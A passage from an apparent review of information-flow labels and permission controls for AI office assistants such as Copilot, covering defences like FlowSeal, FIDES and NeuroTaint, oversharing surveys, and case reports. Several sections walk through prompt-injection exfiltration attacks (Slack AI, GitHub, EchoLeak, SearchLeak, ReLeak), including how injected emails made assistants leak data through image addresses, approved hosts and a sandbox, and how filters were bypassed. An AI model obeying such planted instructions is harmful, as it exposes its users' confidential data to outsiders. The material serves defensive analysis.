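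With labels alone, the assistant completed no tasks. Every recipient in these scenarios was unknown, and the simulated owners ignored requests for consent, so the interceptor blocked every message. This is an extreme case of label creep, and adding a model's judgement made the system usable. This differed from the prompts because the model had a narrow question to answer, saw only those of the attacker's words that reached the proposed message, and could not skip the check. The 1.3 per cent in the middle row is odd, since blocking every message should prevent all leaks. Either some messages took a route that the interceptor did not cover, or the model that judged the leaks made mistakes.

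FlowSeal did much worse when sharing was appropriate. In another test, someone made a legitimate request for sensitive records, and the owner was ready to consent. FlowSeal delivered 32.7 per cent of the records, while the four prompt-based defences tested delivered between 61.0 and 85.6 per cent. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the assistant asking for consent less often. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the assistant made an average of 0.71 requests per run and still delivered less than a third of the records. In Dana's case, Tom would usually not get the memo even if the lawyers were willing to let him see it. The 72.4 per cent for harmless tasks doesn't reflect this problem, because none of those tasks asked for sensitive information.

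The team also ran a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts that held fictional data. They compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, in which a model judges each flow and advises the assistant whether to proceed. Under one of the new attacks, PrivacyChecker leaked 34.7 per cent of the sensitive items and FlowSeal leaked none. The result shows that the interceptor can work with live services without changes to them. It is weaker evidence for labels, because FlowSeal could block flows while PrivacyChecker could only advise. The test also would have missed paraphrased leaks, because it counted a leak only if a fact appeared word for word in Notion.

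In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, the loop around the language model runs the policy check, and the model plays no part in it. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who dismiss FIDES on the ground that its model performs all the policy enforcement, which would leave it open to their attacks. A reader-set check in that loop would stop the assistant from writing a correctly labelled record to a page that an unauthorised person can open. It would also block harmless text that the assistant wrote after reading the record. FlowSeal uses a second model to avoid blocking such text.

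Shim's team did not run FIDES, explaining that it had a different purpose and would not fit into their benchmark. Their results therefore compare FlowSeal with defences based on a model's judgement, and do not show whether it does better than other systems that use labels.

### Tracing influence after the fact

FIDES and FlowSeal avoid having to determine which document influenced which sentence. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to determine this in *Ghost in the Agent* by examining an agent's logs after the agent has finished. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for a path from each external source to each consequential tool call. It first searches the call for traces of the source, such as a unique marker it had added to the source text, a copied phrase or a passage with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it replaces the source text in the log with neutral text, then has a language model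 judge from the edited log whether the agent would still have made the call.

That second step looks for implicit flows, which label tracking usually ignores. In principle, it could detect that the routine reminder to Tom depended on the legal memo, even though the reminder contained none of the memo's content. But its answer is only a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. NeuroTaint also saves its records between sessions, so it can connect a document read on Monday to a report written on Thursday.

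Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source was meant to reach or influence the tool call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. Their version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases that depended on influence without copying. Most of its misses were cases where repeated paraphrasing had left little resemblance to the source.

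The comparison with FIDES has limited value. The FIDES baseline raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it wasn't working properly there. The real FIDES labels the model's output so cautiously that it should miss very little within a single session and raise many false alarms.

NeuroTaint's false-alarm count may be too low. It treated two passages as similar in meaning if they scored at least 0.60 on a similarity scale, but the threshold was 0.95 for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the scenarios with no real influence, NeuroTaint was least sensitive where any alarm would have been false. A firm examining its own logs could not raise the threshold in this way, because it would not know in advance which flows were harmless.

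Even if the counts are accurate, NeuroTaint could not replace the policy check. It reports a leak after the email has been sent, and a persistent attacker could exploit a miss rate of 13 flows in 200. It would be more useful for reviewing logs, or for estimating how often a cautious label blocks a message that contains nothing restricted.

In the same experiments, NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of the intended flows with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the model used for the main results, but 54.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues think the share fell because the stronger model often refused before it reached the dangerous call. If so, the model's own judgement prevented many of the leaks, but NeuroTaint still found about 109 of the 200 flows.

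Opus 4.6 did better as a reviewer. Cai and colleagues gave it the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged in the main run and asked which ones to block. It chose 179 of the 200 real flows and none of the false alarms, while GPT-4.1-mini caught only 126. FlowSeal similarly uses software to pick out the doubtful cases and a model to judge each one. A firm could use a similar arrangement to ask Dana for fewer approvals, if it accepted that the model would sometimes be wrong.

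### Labels and users in the experiments

In all of these tests, the researchers decided what was sensitive or untrustworthy. Costa's team worked backwards from the attacks, Shim's team registered the records that each scenario treated as private, and Cai's team chose the sources and the consequential tool calls. An office has to work this out from file permissions and habit, and these would leave the salary spreadsheet open to all staff. Girrens and Wang list the effect of wrong policies as a question for future work.

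The tests also involve very few people. AgentDojo has one user, whose assistant faces an attacker. FlowSeal's formal model has three levels, for the owner's records, the assistant's memory and the outside world, which is enough for one owner and one curious outsider. It does not represent a summary drawn from legal and sales files that share only some readers. Costa and colleagues used reader sets, but their completion rates don't separate refusals caused by reader sets from those caused by distrust of the source.

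Some 2026 benchmarks use settings more like an office. *MuPPET* places an assistant in a workplace group chat, where it speaks for one employee and may know things the others should not. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a Slack channel shared by two customer organisations, where the agent must reply without revealing anything about one customer to the other. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, a shared assistant serves simulated users with different permissions, some of whom try to persuade it to reveal protected information. The assistant leaked information under that pressure, so the researchers recommended authorisation checks outside the model.

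These benchmarks would be good for testing reader sets, because each message has several possible audiences and no single user owns all the data. The experiments on FIDES, SPA and FlowSeal do not report how often shrinking reader sets would block an ordinary email between colleagues. Dana's firm would need to know that rate before switching on the checks.

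## Surveys and reports of assistants showing staff too much

Dana's assistant stayed within her permissions when it used the open salary spreadsheet to price a bid. Preventing that kind of leak depends on how the firm shares and labels its files.

### How files end up open to everyone

Firms rarely mean to show salaries to all their staff. alexpozin's *From Oversharing to Optimization* (2024), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, lists five common causes of oversharing. Three are settings that include the whole organisation: a site open to all staff, a sharing option that defaults to "everyone", and a ready-made group containing every employee. The other two are a mismatch between the permissions on a site and those on its files, such as an open folder inside a restricted site, and a lack of labels that would limit access and sharing.

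Each of these can start with a reasonable choice. Someone sharing an agenda with forty colleagues picks "everyone" because it is quicker than typing each name. Two years later, a different person saves a pay review in the same place. Old groups cause similar trouble because people change jobs and nobody removes them from the list.

Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. This seems to be true, apart from bugs such as one in 2026 that let Copilot summarise some emails despite their confidentiality labels. But the restriction doesn't protect data that users were given permission to view by mistake. In its guidance for administrators, Microsoft calls this problem, known as oversharing, "one of the most common risks" of deploying Copilot.

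### What obscurity used to protect

Redmond (2026) writes in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that before Copilot, permissions were messy and unmanaged, and organisations relied on obscurity for security. An open file was fairly safe if nobody knew where it was.

Staff at NTNU, a Norwegian university, tested Copilot in 2024 and kept hearing that it brought no new risk, since it could only do what a user could already do by hand. In *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024) responded that an employee could in theory read every email and chat message he had exchanged with a colleague to judge her mood, but this might take him many hours, while Copilot can do it in seconds. They assumed throughout the project that somebody will do whatever is possible.

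Their reply is convincing and applies to more than nosy employees, because an assistant can also find a confidential file when asked an innocent question, as Dana's did. John describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter and learns from a restructuring plan that her job ends in February.

The mood example differs from the salary spreadsheet because no file records the colleague's mood, and the employee properly received every message. Copilot judges the mood by combining the messages, and Skipenes and colleagues warn that it may invent feelings when it has too little information. Correcting the permissions on individual files would not prevent such judgements.

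### What the surveys asked

The largest recent survey is Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026). Between May and July 2026, the research company Censuswide questioned 327 people responsible for IT or security decisions at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reported that 76 per cent had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43 per cent had first completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing risk.

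The 43 per cent could be a share of all respondents (about 141 organisations) or of organisations with AI agents deployed (no more than about 107), because Poireault's article describes it both ways. Respondents also judged for themselves whether their reviews had been thorough.

Syskit's more interesting figures compare what respondents believed with what they reported about their own systems:

| Belief or precaution | What respondents also reported |
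|---|---|
| 91% were confident AI would show users only content they were authorised to see | 58% said the wrong departments could open confidential content |
| 83% were confident they knew exactly who could see sensitive data | 4% could produce a full access report within an hour |
| 99% had audit logging switched on | 27% actively reviewed the logs, with alerts |

If everyone answered both questions in the first row, at least 49 per cent of respondents gave both answers. The answers can be consistent if "authorised" means whatever the permissions allow, because an assistant that shows a sales clerk a disciplinary file she has permission to open has then shown her only authorised content. But if "authorised" means what the firm intended her to see, these respondents had little reason for confidence.

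Some of the other figures are easy to overinterpret. Forty-one per cent of organisations had sites open to all staff, but this can be appropriate, for example for a site with a holiday calendar. Thirty-nine per cent had confirmed a security incident in the past two years, but the question covered any incident caused by wrong settings or excessive access in Microsoft 365, whether or not AI was involved.

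CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports a survey of 279 people in similar jobs, 86 per cent of them in the United States. It found that 66 per cent of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential data in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal sites. This figure combines delays of any length with cancellations. It is compatible with Syskit's result because a firm can delay Copilot and still deploy it later.

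The reason for the delays is somewhat uncertain. According to CoreView's release, 73 per cent of organisations are concerned that AI is already bringing up sensitive information internally. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) instead reports that 73 per cent of the organisations that delayed did so because confidential information might be exposed. If Palmer is right, only about 48 per cent of the whole sample delayed for that reason, and CoreView's headline is too strong.

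Both sponsors sell tools for managing Microsoft 365, and CoreView's release promotes its SharePoint product. Each company benefits if customers worry about their permissions, though this doesn't make the answers false. More importantly, neither survey counted leaks. Managers' worry or confidence may not reflect whether leaks happened, partly because they may not have been told about them.

### Reports of actual exposure

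ShareGate, another vendor, did ask about leaks involving AI. Its press release, *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, reprinted in the Manchester Times, lists customer and personnel records among the exposed data. This is closer to the right question, but the answers are self-reported.

A much larger number comes from Concentric AI, which sells data security software. It found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. TechRadar reported this under the headline *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025), which describes what Copilot could access rather than what it did access. Neither figure counts leaks, because Copilot also accesses confidential records properly, such as when a payroll officer asks it about the payroll.

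In December 2026 Michael Bargury of Zenity told John, who was writing for Fortune, that his company had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. He didn't say how many or name any employers. Zenity, which had raised $125 million that August, sells software for policing AI agents, so Bargury is well placed to see such cases and has a commercial reason to mention them.

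Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* relays a Business Insider report that Copilot let staff at unnamed customers read HR documents and CEOs' emails.

The best evidence from a body with no product to sell comes from the Australian government's 2024 trial of Copilot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* found that some participants could open documents they should not have had permission to see. It attributed this largely to agencies not properly securing their information before adopting Copilot. One participant, whose agency managed SharePoint poorly, called this a governance problem and "not a Copilot issue". That is a fair view of who should fix the permissions, but Copilot still made the mistakes matter more. The report does not give the number of documents or people involved.

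None of these accounts identifies both an employer and the file that its assistant exposed, and none offers an independent count of incidents. There is good reason to believe that this failure happens, but almost no basis for estimating how often. Incidents are hard to count partly because the logs show no violation, so someone has to notice that the file's owner would have objected, and an employee who has seen colleagues' salaries may not report it. An auditor could get a reasonable estimate by asking the assistant ordinary work questions from a random sample of staff accounts, then asking the files' owners whether those staff should have seen the results.

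### Correcting the permissions

The obvious remedy is to fix the permissions, which protects files from both people and assistants. Microsoft advises administrators to make sharing links work only for named people by default, hide the all-staff group from the sharing menu and archive unused sites. It also advises them to find an owner for every site and ask the owners of widely shared sites to review who has access.

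This depends on workspaces having owners with enough time. In Syskit's survey, more than nine in ten organisations had workspaces without an owner, and only 16 per cent had data ownership that worked in practice. CoreView found that 63 per cent postponed or limited access reviews because they took too long.

While a review is pending, an administrator can restrict a site to a chosen group. This is a form of mandatory access control, and it would keep Dana out of the salary spreadsheet. Microsoft also offers a weaker setting that hides a site from Copilot and organisation-wide search but leaves its permissions unchanged. This mostly just makes the site's files hard to find again. Heil (2026) describes a test in which another kind of agent still found a file on a hidden site, in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents*.

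### Labels that do not come from permissions

A label copied from the salary spreadsheet's permissions would let the assistant show Dana the figures and email them to Tom, but not to a supplier. Copied labels can therefore keep the salaries inside the firm but not inside the personnel department.

A central rule could do that. Let P be the people whom the file's permissions admit, and C the people whom the firm's rule for salary data admits. The label should then be their intersection:

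permitted readers = P ∩ C = all staff ∩ personnel = personnel

An intersection never adds readers, so a central label that is too lenient doesn't expose the file more than before, unless staff come to rely on the labels and become careless about permissions. A label that is too strict keeps people from files they need. The software also has to apply the rule when the assistant reads the file or answers Dana, which the basic FIDES loop does not do.

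A list of permitted readers cannot express restrictions that depend on purpose. Skipenes and colleagues give the example of someone who applies for two jobs at the university. Administrators must treat the applications as separate cases, and assessments from one must not influence the other. The same official may be allowed to read both files, so a list of readers would let an assistant combine them. A label naming the case could prevent this if the software refused to put material from two cases into one context.

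Purpose labels would be harder to apply to the question about a colleague's mood, because the messages serve many purposes and the objection is to the question itself. Skipenes and colleagues recommend blocking Copilot from places that staff consider informal or private, such as chat and email. More controversially, they also raise the option of denying Copilot to managers who are responsible for staff. Either measure would make the assistant much less useful.

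### How accurate the labels would have to be

Relying on staff to assign these labels is risky, since the Australian trial found sensitive files that staff had not classified or stored appropriately. Skipenes and colleagues made the same complaint about documents containing personal data. Writing about NTNU, which has more than 70,000 users, they dismissed as utopian any measure that begins with "you just have to get the users to".

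The alternative is software that classifies files by their contents. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would exclude files and emails from Cowork's answers if software had already classified them as sensitive, even without a label. Microsoft estimates it will arrive in January 2027.

The case for central labels depends on how often people and classifiers get them wrong, and the evidence above does not settle that. The Australian and Norwegian reports mention badly classified files but give no error rate, and the published Syskit and CoreView figures concern permissions and reviews. A made-up example at least shows what accuracy a firm would need. Suppose it has 100,000 files, of which 1,000 are confidential. A classifier recognises 95 per cent of the confidential files and wrongly marks 2 per cent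 of the others:

| | Marked confidential | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential files | 950 | 50 |
| Other files | 1,980 | 97,020 |

About two-thirds of the marked files would be harmless. If Dana's assistant drew on ten harmless files chosen at random, there would be an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) that at least one was wrongly marked, which could restrict the whole summary.

The 50 missed files may be the bigger problem, because a search for salaries finds any salary file that is still accessible. Suppose ten files, including drafts and old copies, contain the same pay figures. If the classifier's errors are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Copies resemble each other, so the errors would probably occur together and the true chance would lie between 5 and 40 per cent. Skipenes and colleagues observed that Copilot does not distinguish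 drafts from final documents, so a forgotten draft would expose the figures just as a final version would.

A firm could easily measure how many files are wrongly marked by checking a sample of marked files with their owners. Misses are harder to measure, because only about one in 1,900 unmarked files in this example is confidential, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain an average of about 0.5 confidential files. A tester would probably find one much sooner by using an ordinary staff account to ask the assistant about pay.

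## Case reports of data stolen through assistants

Outsiders can also use an assistant to steal data, whereas nobody set out to steal the salary spreadsheet that Dana's assistant found. Security researchers demonstrated this in at least five well-documented cases between August 2024 and December 2026. Each time, they put instructions where an assistant would read them, and the assistant followed them with its user's permissions. None of the researchers reported a theft from a real company.

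### Slack AI and the GitHub tool server

Slack AI answers employees' questions using the messages in their company's Slack workspace. In August 2024 PromptArmor, a security company, showed that someone with an account in the workspace could steal a colleague's private data by posting instructions for Slack AI in a public channel. In the demonstration, the colleague had stored an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to log in to another, in a private channel. When the colleague asked Slack AI about the key, the answer included a link with the key in its address. If the colleague clicked the link, the key went to whoever ran the server at that address.

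Slack at first replied that every member of a workspace is meant to be able to search its public channels. This was true, but it only addressed who may read a message. Slack AI also followed instructions in the message, and integrity labels address that flaw. Slack later said it had deployed a fix and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Its tool server lets an AI agent read and change them with the user's permissions. Anyone can post issues, which are bug reports and requests, on a public repository. In May 2025 another security company, Invariant Labs, asked an agent to look at the issues on one. The agent followed instructions contained in an issue, read the user's private repositories and copied personal details into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could see them.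 The user only had to ask about the issues and approve the agent's tool calls, and many users turn such approvals off.

Invariant argued that GitHub could not fix this by patching the server alone, since each tool had worked as designed. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. GitHub later added labels to the data the server returns, and Microsoft used a version of the attack to explain the labels. They mark the public issue as untrusted and the private repository's contents as private, so a policy can forbid an agent that has read both from posting publicly. An agent that reads only public repositories, or only private ones, can finish its task without interruption.

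### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, published a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could start the attack by emailing an employee, who didn't have to open the email. When she later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email, Copilot followed the instructions in it and put data into the address of an image. Her browser then requested the image automatically. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee still has to use Copilot.

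The email could extract anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail, files and chats. The context held only part of what she could open, but Copilot fetches material relevant to the user's question, so an employee working on a confidential contract would probably have parts of it in the context.

The researchers got past a Microsoft classifier that looked for injected instructions, software that removed links to outside sites, and a browser restriction that allowed images to load only from approved hosts. The restriction failed because the approved hosts included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from an outside address on request. Ravia argues that injected instructions are inherently difficult to detect because instructions for an assistant can look like instructions for a colleague. He knew of no setting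 that would have let an administrator prevent the attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the report to 11 June. Two days later, Abdullahi (2025) reported in *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* that Microsoft had mitigated the flaw. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. He thinks an outside email should not be able to relate to internal data at all. Taken literally, this would stop Dana from asking the assistant to compare a supplier's quotation with the Harlow contract. With labels, the assistant could still read both documents and show her the comparison, because labels restrict only where the result can go next.

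### SearchLeak

The SearchLeak vulnerability (CVE-2026-42824) let an attacker steal data from an employee's mailbox if she clicked one link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis found that a link to a genuine Microsoft address could carry a request for Copilot's enterprise search. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the request without her typing anything. It searched her mailbox and put what it found into an image address on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The browser loaded this address because Bing was on its list of approved hosts. Bing then fetched the image from the attacker's server, which received the data.

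Microsoft had a filter to make such output harmless, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had requested the image.

The demonstration took the title of an email, which sometimes reveals a sign-in code. Taler says the attack could also have reached the text of emails, meeting details and files, because the search used the employee's permissions. Unlike EchoLeak, which relied on the employee's question, this attack let the attacker choose what to search for.

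Published severity scores for the flaw differ. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), scores it 6.5 out of 10 and rates it "Critical" on a separate scale. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes this and says Microsoft and the database both gave 6.5.

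CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) supports the report of a higher score. Its change history shows a second analysis on 8 June that classed the flaw as needing no user action, which raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5. Taler's attack needs a click, so Microsoft's score describes it better.

According to the advisory, Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw and customers did not need to take any action. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited.

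### ReLeak

In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) announced three more zero-click flaws in Copilot on 3 December 2026. The team that found them had also found EchoLeak, and is now called Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Each attack began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and each could take data that the employee had permission to read. The attacks used different methods to send the data out.

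In the first, the browser loaded an image through Bing, as with SearchLeak, but this time the employee didn't need to click a link. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the file in the background. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the findings, reports that in tests the servers did this between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

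The third used the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers made code inside it send data straight to an outside server. The flaw's severity score rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6. Agents that firms build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, though Antipov says nobody had confirmed that the flaw affected them.

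Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft patched the sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the image path on 15 November. The image path stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Cato said it knew of no affected customers, a weaker assurance than the one Ravia attributes to Microsoft about EchoLeak.

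### The cases replayed with labels

FIDES has two basic policies. The trusted-action policy restricts what may influence an action, and the permitted-reader policy restricts who may receive data. If each of these assistants had labelled everything it read and enforced both policies, it would have had to treat any outside address as readable by everyone, because software usually can't tell who runs an outside server.

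The table works out from the published descriptions what would probably have happened. It is reasoning, not a test.

| Case | Source of the instructions and its integrity label | Data and its permitted readers | Sink | Policy that would have refused | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | A colleague's public post: untrusted only if the firm distrusts colleagues' posts | API key: members of the private channel | Link in the answer | Permitted-reader, and trusted-action if the post is untrusted | The software checks links before showing them |
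| GitHub | A stranger's issue: untrusted | Private repositories: people with access | Proposed change to a public project | Both | Every write to a repository goes through the check |
| EchoLeak | Outside email: untrusted | Mail, files and chats: people who may read all the sources | Image address | Both | Showing an image counts as an action and a sink, even on an approved host |
| SearchLeak | Text in a link: probably trusted by default | Mail and files: people who may read all the sources | Image address | Permitted-reader, and trusted-action if the link's text or a search result is untrusted | The check runs before the browser requests the image |
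| ReLeak, image | Outside email: untrusted | As for EchoLeak | Image address | Both | As for EchoLeak |
| ReLeak, file | Outside email: untrusted | As for EchoLeak | Link that a server follows later | Both | Saving such a link counts as sending data, or the server checks the file's labels |
| ReLeak, sandbox | Outside email: untrusted | As for EchoLeak | Network traffic from running code | Trusted-action, and permitted-reader if the sandbox is listed as a way out | Running code counts as a consequential action |

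The Slack case shows the danger of labelling everyone inside the firm as trusted. The attacker needed a workspace account, which a contractor or disgruntled employee might have. If the software had labelled every colleague as trusted, only the permitted-reader policy would have protected the key.

### Exits that are not tool calls

Of the seven exfiltration routes in the table, GitHub's is the only one where a tool call itself delivered the data to an unauthorised reader. In four others, the data left through a link or image in the assistant's answer. The basic FIDES loop checks only tool calls, so it would have missed those four even with perfect labels.

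The remaining two are harder to classify. An assistant would normally save a file or run code through a tool call, which the software could check. But if Copilot saves a file that only Dana can open, the permitted-reader policy correctly allows this. The leak happens minutes later, when a different program opens the file and follows a link in it. Lampson's rule about confined programs that call other programs covers this case, and Microsoft could apply it by making its background service check the file's labels. More simply, Microsoft could stop Copilot from saving any outside link that a server will fetch automatically.

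Approved hosts can also leak data. Microsoft suggests treating links to hosts that are "not explicitly allow-listed" as public channels. This rule would have caught the Slack link, but in EchoLeak and SearchLeak the browser contacted an approved Microsoft host, which then contacted the attacker's server. If the policy check had used the browser's list, it would have approved both requests. That list covers hosts that are safe to load images from, but a policy check needs a shorter list of hosts that will not pass the address on to anyone else. Denning's warning that it is hard to find every operation that moves information applies to Bing as well as to programs.

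Labels have one advantage over the filter in SearchLeak, which ran too late because it had to inspect Copilot's finished text. The context already has a label before the model starts its answer, so the software could use that label to disable outside images from the start, without having to recognise an attack. But after reading one internal email, Copilot could not show any outside image or any outside link that the model had composed. It could still show a link copied unchanged from a public page, although the choice of link might reveal a little information.

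The sandbox leak is the best argument for enforcing both policies. Any designer who believed Microsoft's documentation would have assumed that no data could leave the sandbox, so the permitted-reader policy would have let the code run. The trusted-action policy would have blocked it because the outsider's email was in the context, whether or not the sandbox leaked. But under that policy, Dana would also have to give approval before Copilot could run calculations on a supplier's quotation. A designer who thought the sandbox was sealed might have exempted it from the trusted-action policy, and then neither policy would have stopped the leak.

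### A request the user never wrote

In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived where the user's request normally goes. FIDES trusts the user's request by default, and a system that did so without checking where the request came from would have treated the attacker's text as Dana's request.

The result would then have depended on what Copilot found. A sign-in code usually arrives by email from an outside service. Reading that email would have made the context untrusted, so the trusted-action policy would have blocked the image from loading. If the attacker had asked for an internal salary file instead, the request and the file would both have been trusted, and the policy would have allowed the leak.

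Microsoft's sample rule for Teams messages has the same weakness, because it skips the reader check when the whole context is trusted. If Microsoft applied that rule to images, an attacker could steal the salary file through a link like the one in SearchLeak. A permitted-reader policy that always applied would stop this, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the request.

The integrity label would also be easy to correct. Software can tell whether text came from a keyboard or from a web address, so it could label text from an address as untrusted. A firm's intranet could still offer links containing ready-made questions, for example. Copilot could search for the answers and show them on the employee's screen, but it could not send anything out without approval.

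Requiring Dana to press a button before the request runs would help less, because she might approve text without reading it, particularly if the link appeared to come from a colleague. Pasted text is harder still to handle, because the software could not reliably distinguish a supplier's email that she pasted in from text she wrote herself.

### What the absence of known thefts means

Companies that sell security products found all five flaws, and Ravia's report promotes Aim's own protection against attacks like EchoLeak. This commercial interest affects which flaws the public hears about, but it isn't a reason to doubt the findings, and Microsoft fixed the flaws in its own product. Researchers publish successful attacks on widely used products, so the three Copilot cases don't show that Copilot is less safe than its competitors. Microsoft also publishes advisories for flaws that customers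 don't need to fix themselves, which makes its problems more visible.

The reports don't include the rate at which Microsoft's filters stopped malicious emails, or how often an employee's question would have retrieved one that got through, so a firm couldn't use them to estimate its chance of losing a contract this way.

The absence of known thefts is also more reassuring in some cases than in others. For EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak's image and file paths, the data passed through Microsoft's services, so Microsoft may have had records to search. The sandbox sent data directly to an outside server, so a search for thefts would need records of traffic that was not supposed to exist.

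### Patches and recurrence

Microsoft's defenders can reply that filters and patches worked. Researchers reported each Copilot flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it without customers having to install anything. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses, and fixing any one would have stopped the attack. Patches also rarely block legitimate work, whereas the label checks in FIDES blocked some in tests.

That defence is reasonable for any single fix but less convincing over the whole period. In June 2025 an unread email could make Copilot put data in an image address and send it out through a Microsoft service. Thirteen months later the same researchers began reporting that an unread email could still do this, and could also send data out by two other routes. Microsoft announced the fix for SearchLeak on 4 June 2026, and by 20 August Cato had reported another leak through Bing. Microsoft didn't say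 in its advisory which of SearchLeak's three weaknesses it had fixed, so the patch may not have changed Bing's part in the attack. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made".

According to The Next Web, Varonis used a malicious link against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt, and Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Varonis had done so again, this time also planting false entries in the assistant's memory. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026), published the same month, described how Rubrik Zero Labs used a Word document to break out of a Copilot sandbox.

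Finding such flaws is also getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust their next attempt. An attacker could do the same, which strengthens Christodorescu and colleagues' objection to defences that work 99 per cent of the time. Microsoft could use such agents to look for ways data could leak before it releases a feature.

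Labels alone would not end this cycle. When Copilot gained the ability to create files, someone designing a policy check would have had to realise that a server might later follow the links inside them. Microsoft's engineers missed this route for leaking data when they built the feature, and they could have missed it again when listing sinks. The trusted-action policy adds a second safeguard, because it would restrict what Copilot does after reading an outsider's email even if nobody had noticed the route. This would work only if creating a file counted as a consequential action from the day the feature shipped.

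## Labels in products on the market

Microsoft 365 Copilot already responds to labels on files and emails, and Microsoft says more than 30 million people have paid licences for it. The labels mainly control what Copilot may read. The formal models also require a check on where its output goes, which Microsoft offers mostly as experimental software for programmers.

### What a sensitivity label blocks

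Microsoft's sensitivity labels are names such as "Confidential" that staff or software attach to files and emails. A label alone doesn't keep Copilot out of a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" even when no rule for Copilot mentions that label. An administrator can make a label restrict Copilot in two main ways.

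A label can encrypt a file and give each reader specific rights, including EXTRACT, which permits copying text. According to Microsoft, Copilot won't summarise a file for a user who can view it but lacks EXTRACT, though it can give them a link to the file.

The other is a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which bars Copilot from processing files and emails with the listed labels. Copilot can still cite the memo as a source, but Microsoft says Copilot does not use the contents. The rule doesn't change who can open the memo.

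A DLP rule would keep the lawyers' lowest price out of Dana's email to Tom, because the price would never enter Copilot's context. The rule would also stop Copilot from summarising the memo for Dana alone, even though she is allowed to read it. A reader set would permit that summary and restrict only where it could be sent. Firms that want Copilot's help with sensitive work therefore have a reason to apply DLP rules to as few labels as possible.

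The rules also have gaps, most of them listed in Microsoft's documentation from April 2026:

- DLP does not scan files that a user uploads with a prompt. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, reported on 1 December that this was still true, and that most of the newly announced controls would enter preview in January 2027.
- The rules cover only emails sent since the start of 2025, and they don't cover calendar invitations.
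- Copilot does not recognise labels on Teams chats and meetings. Files also don't inherit the label of the site that holds them.
- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data from outside services.

Microsoft has closed some gaps. In the April documentation, the rules covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but by July Microsoft (2026) listed support for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all storage locations as launched. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) reported that in November Microsoft was extending DLP to Cowork, which matters because Cowork can send email.

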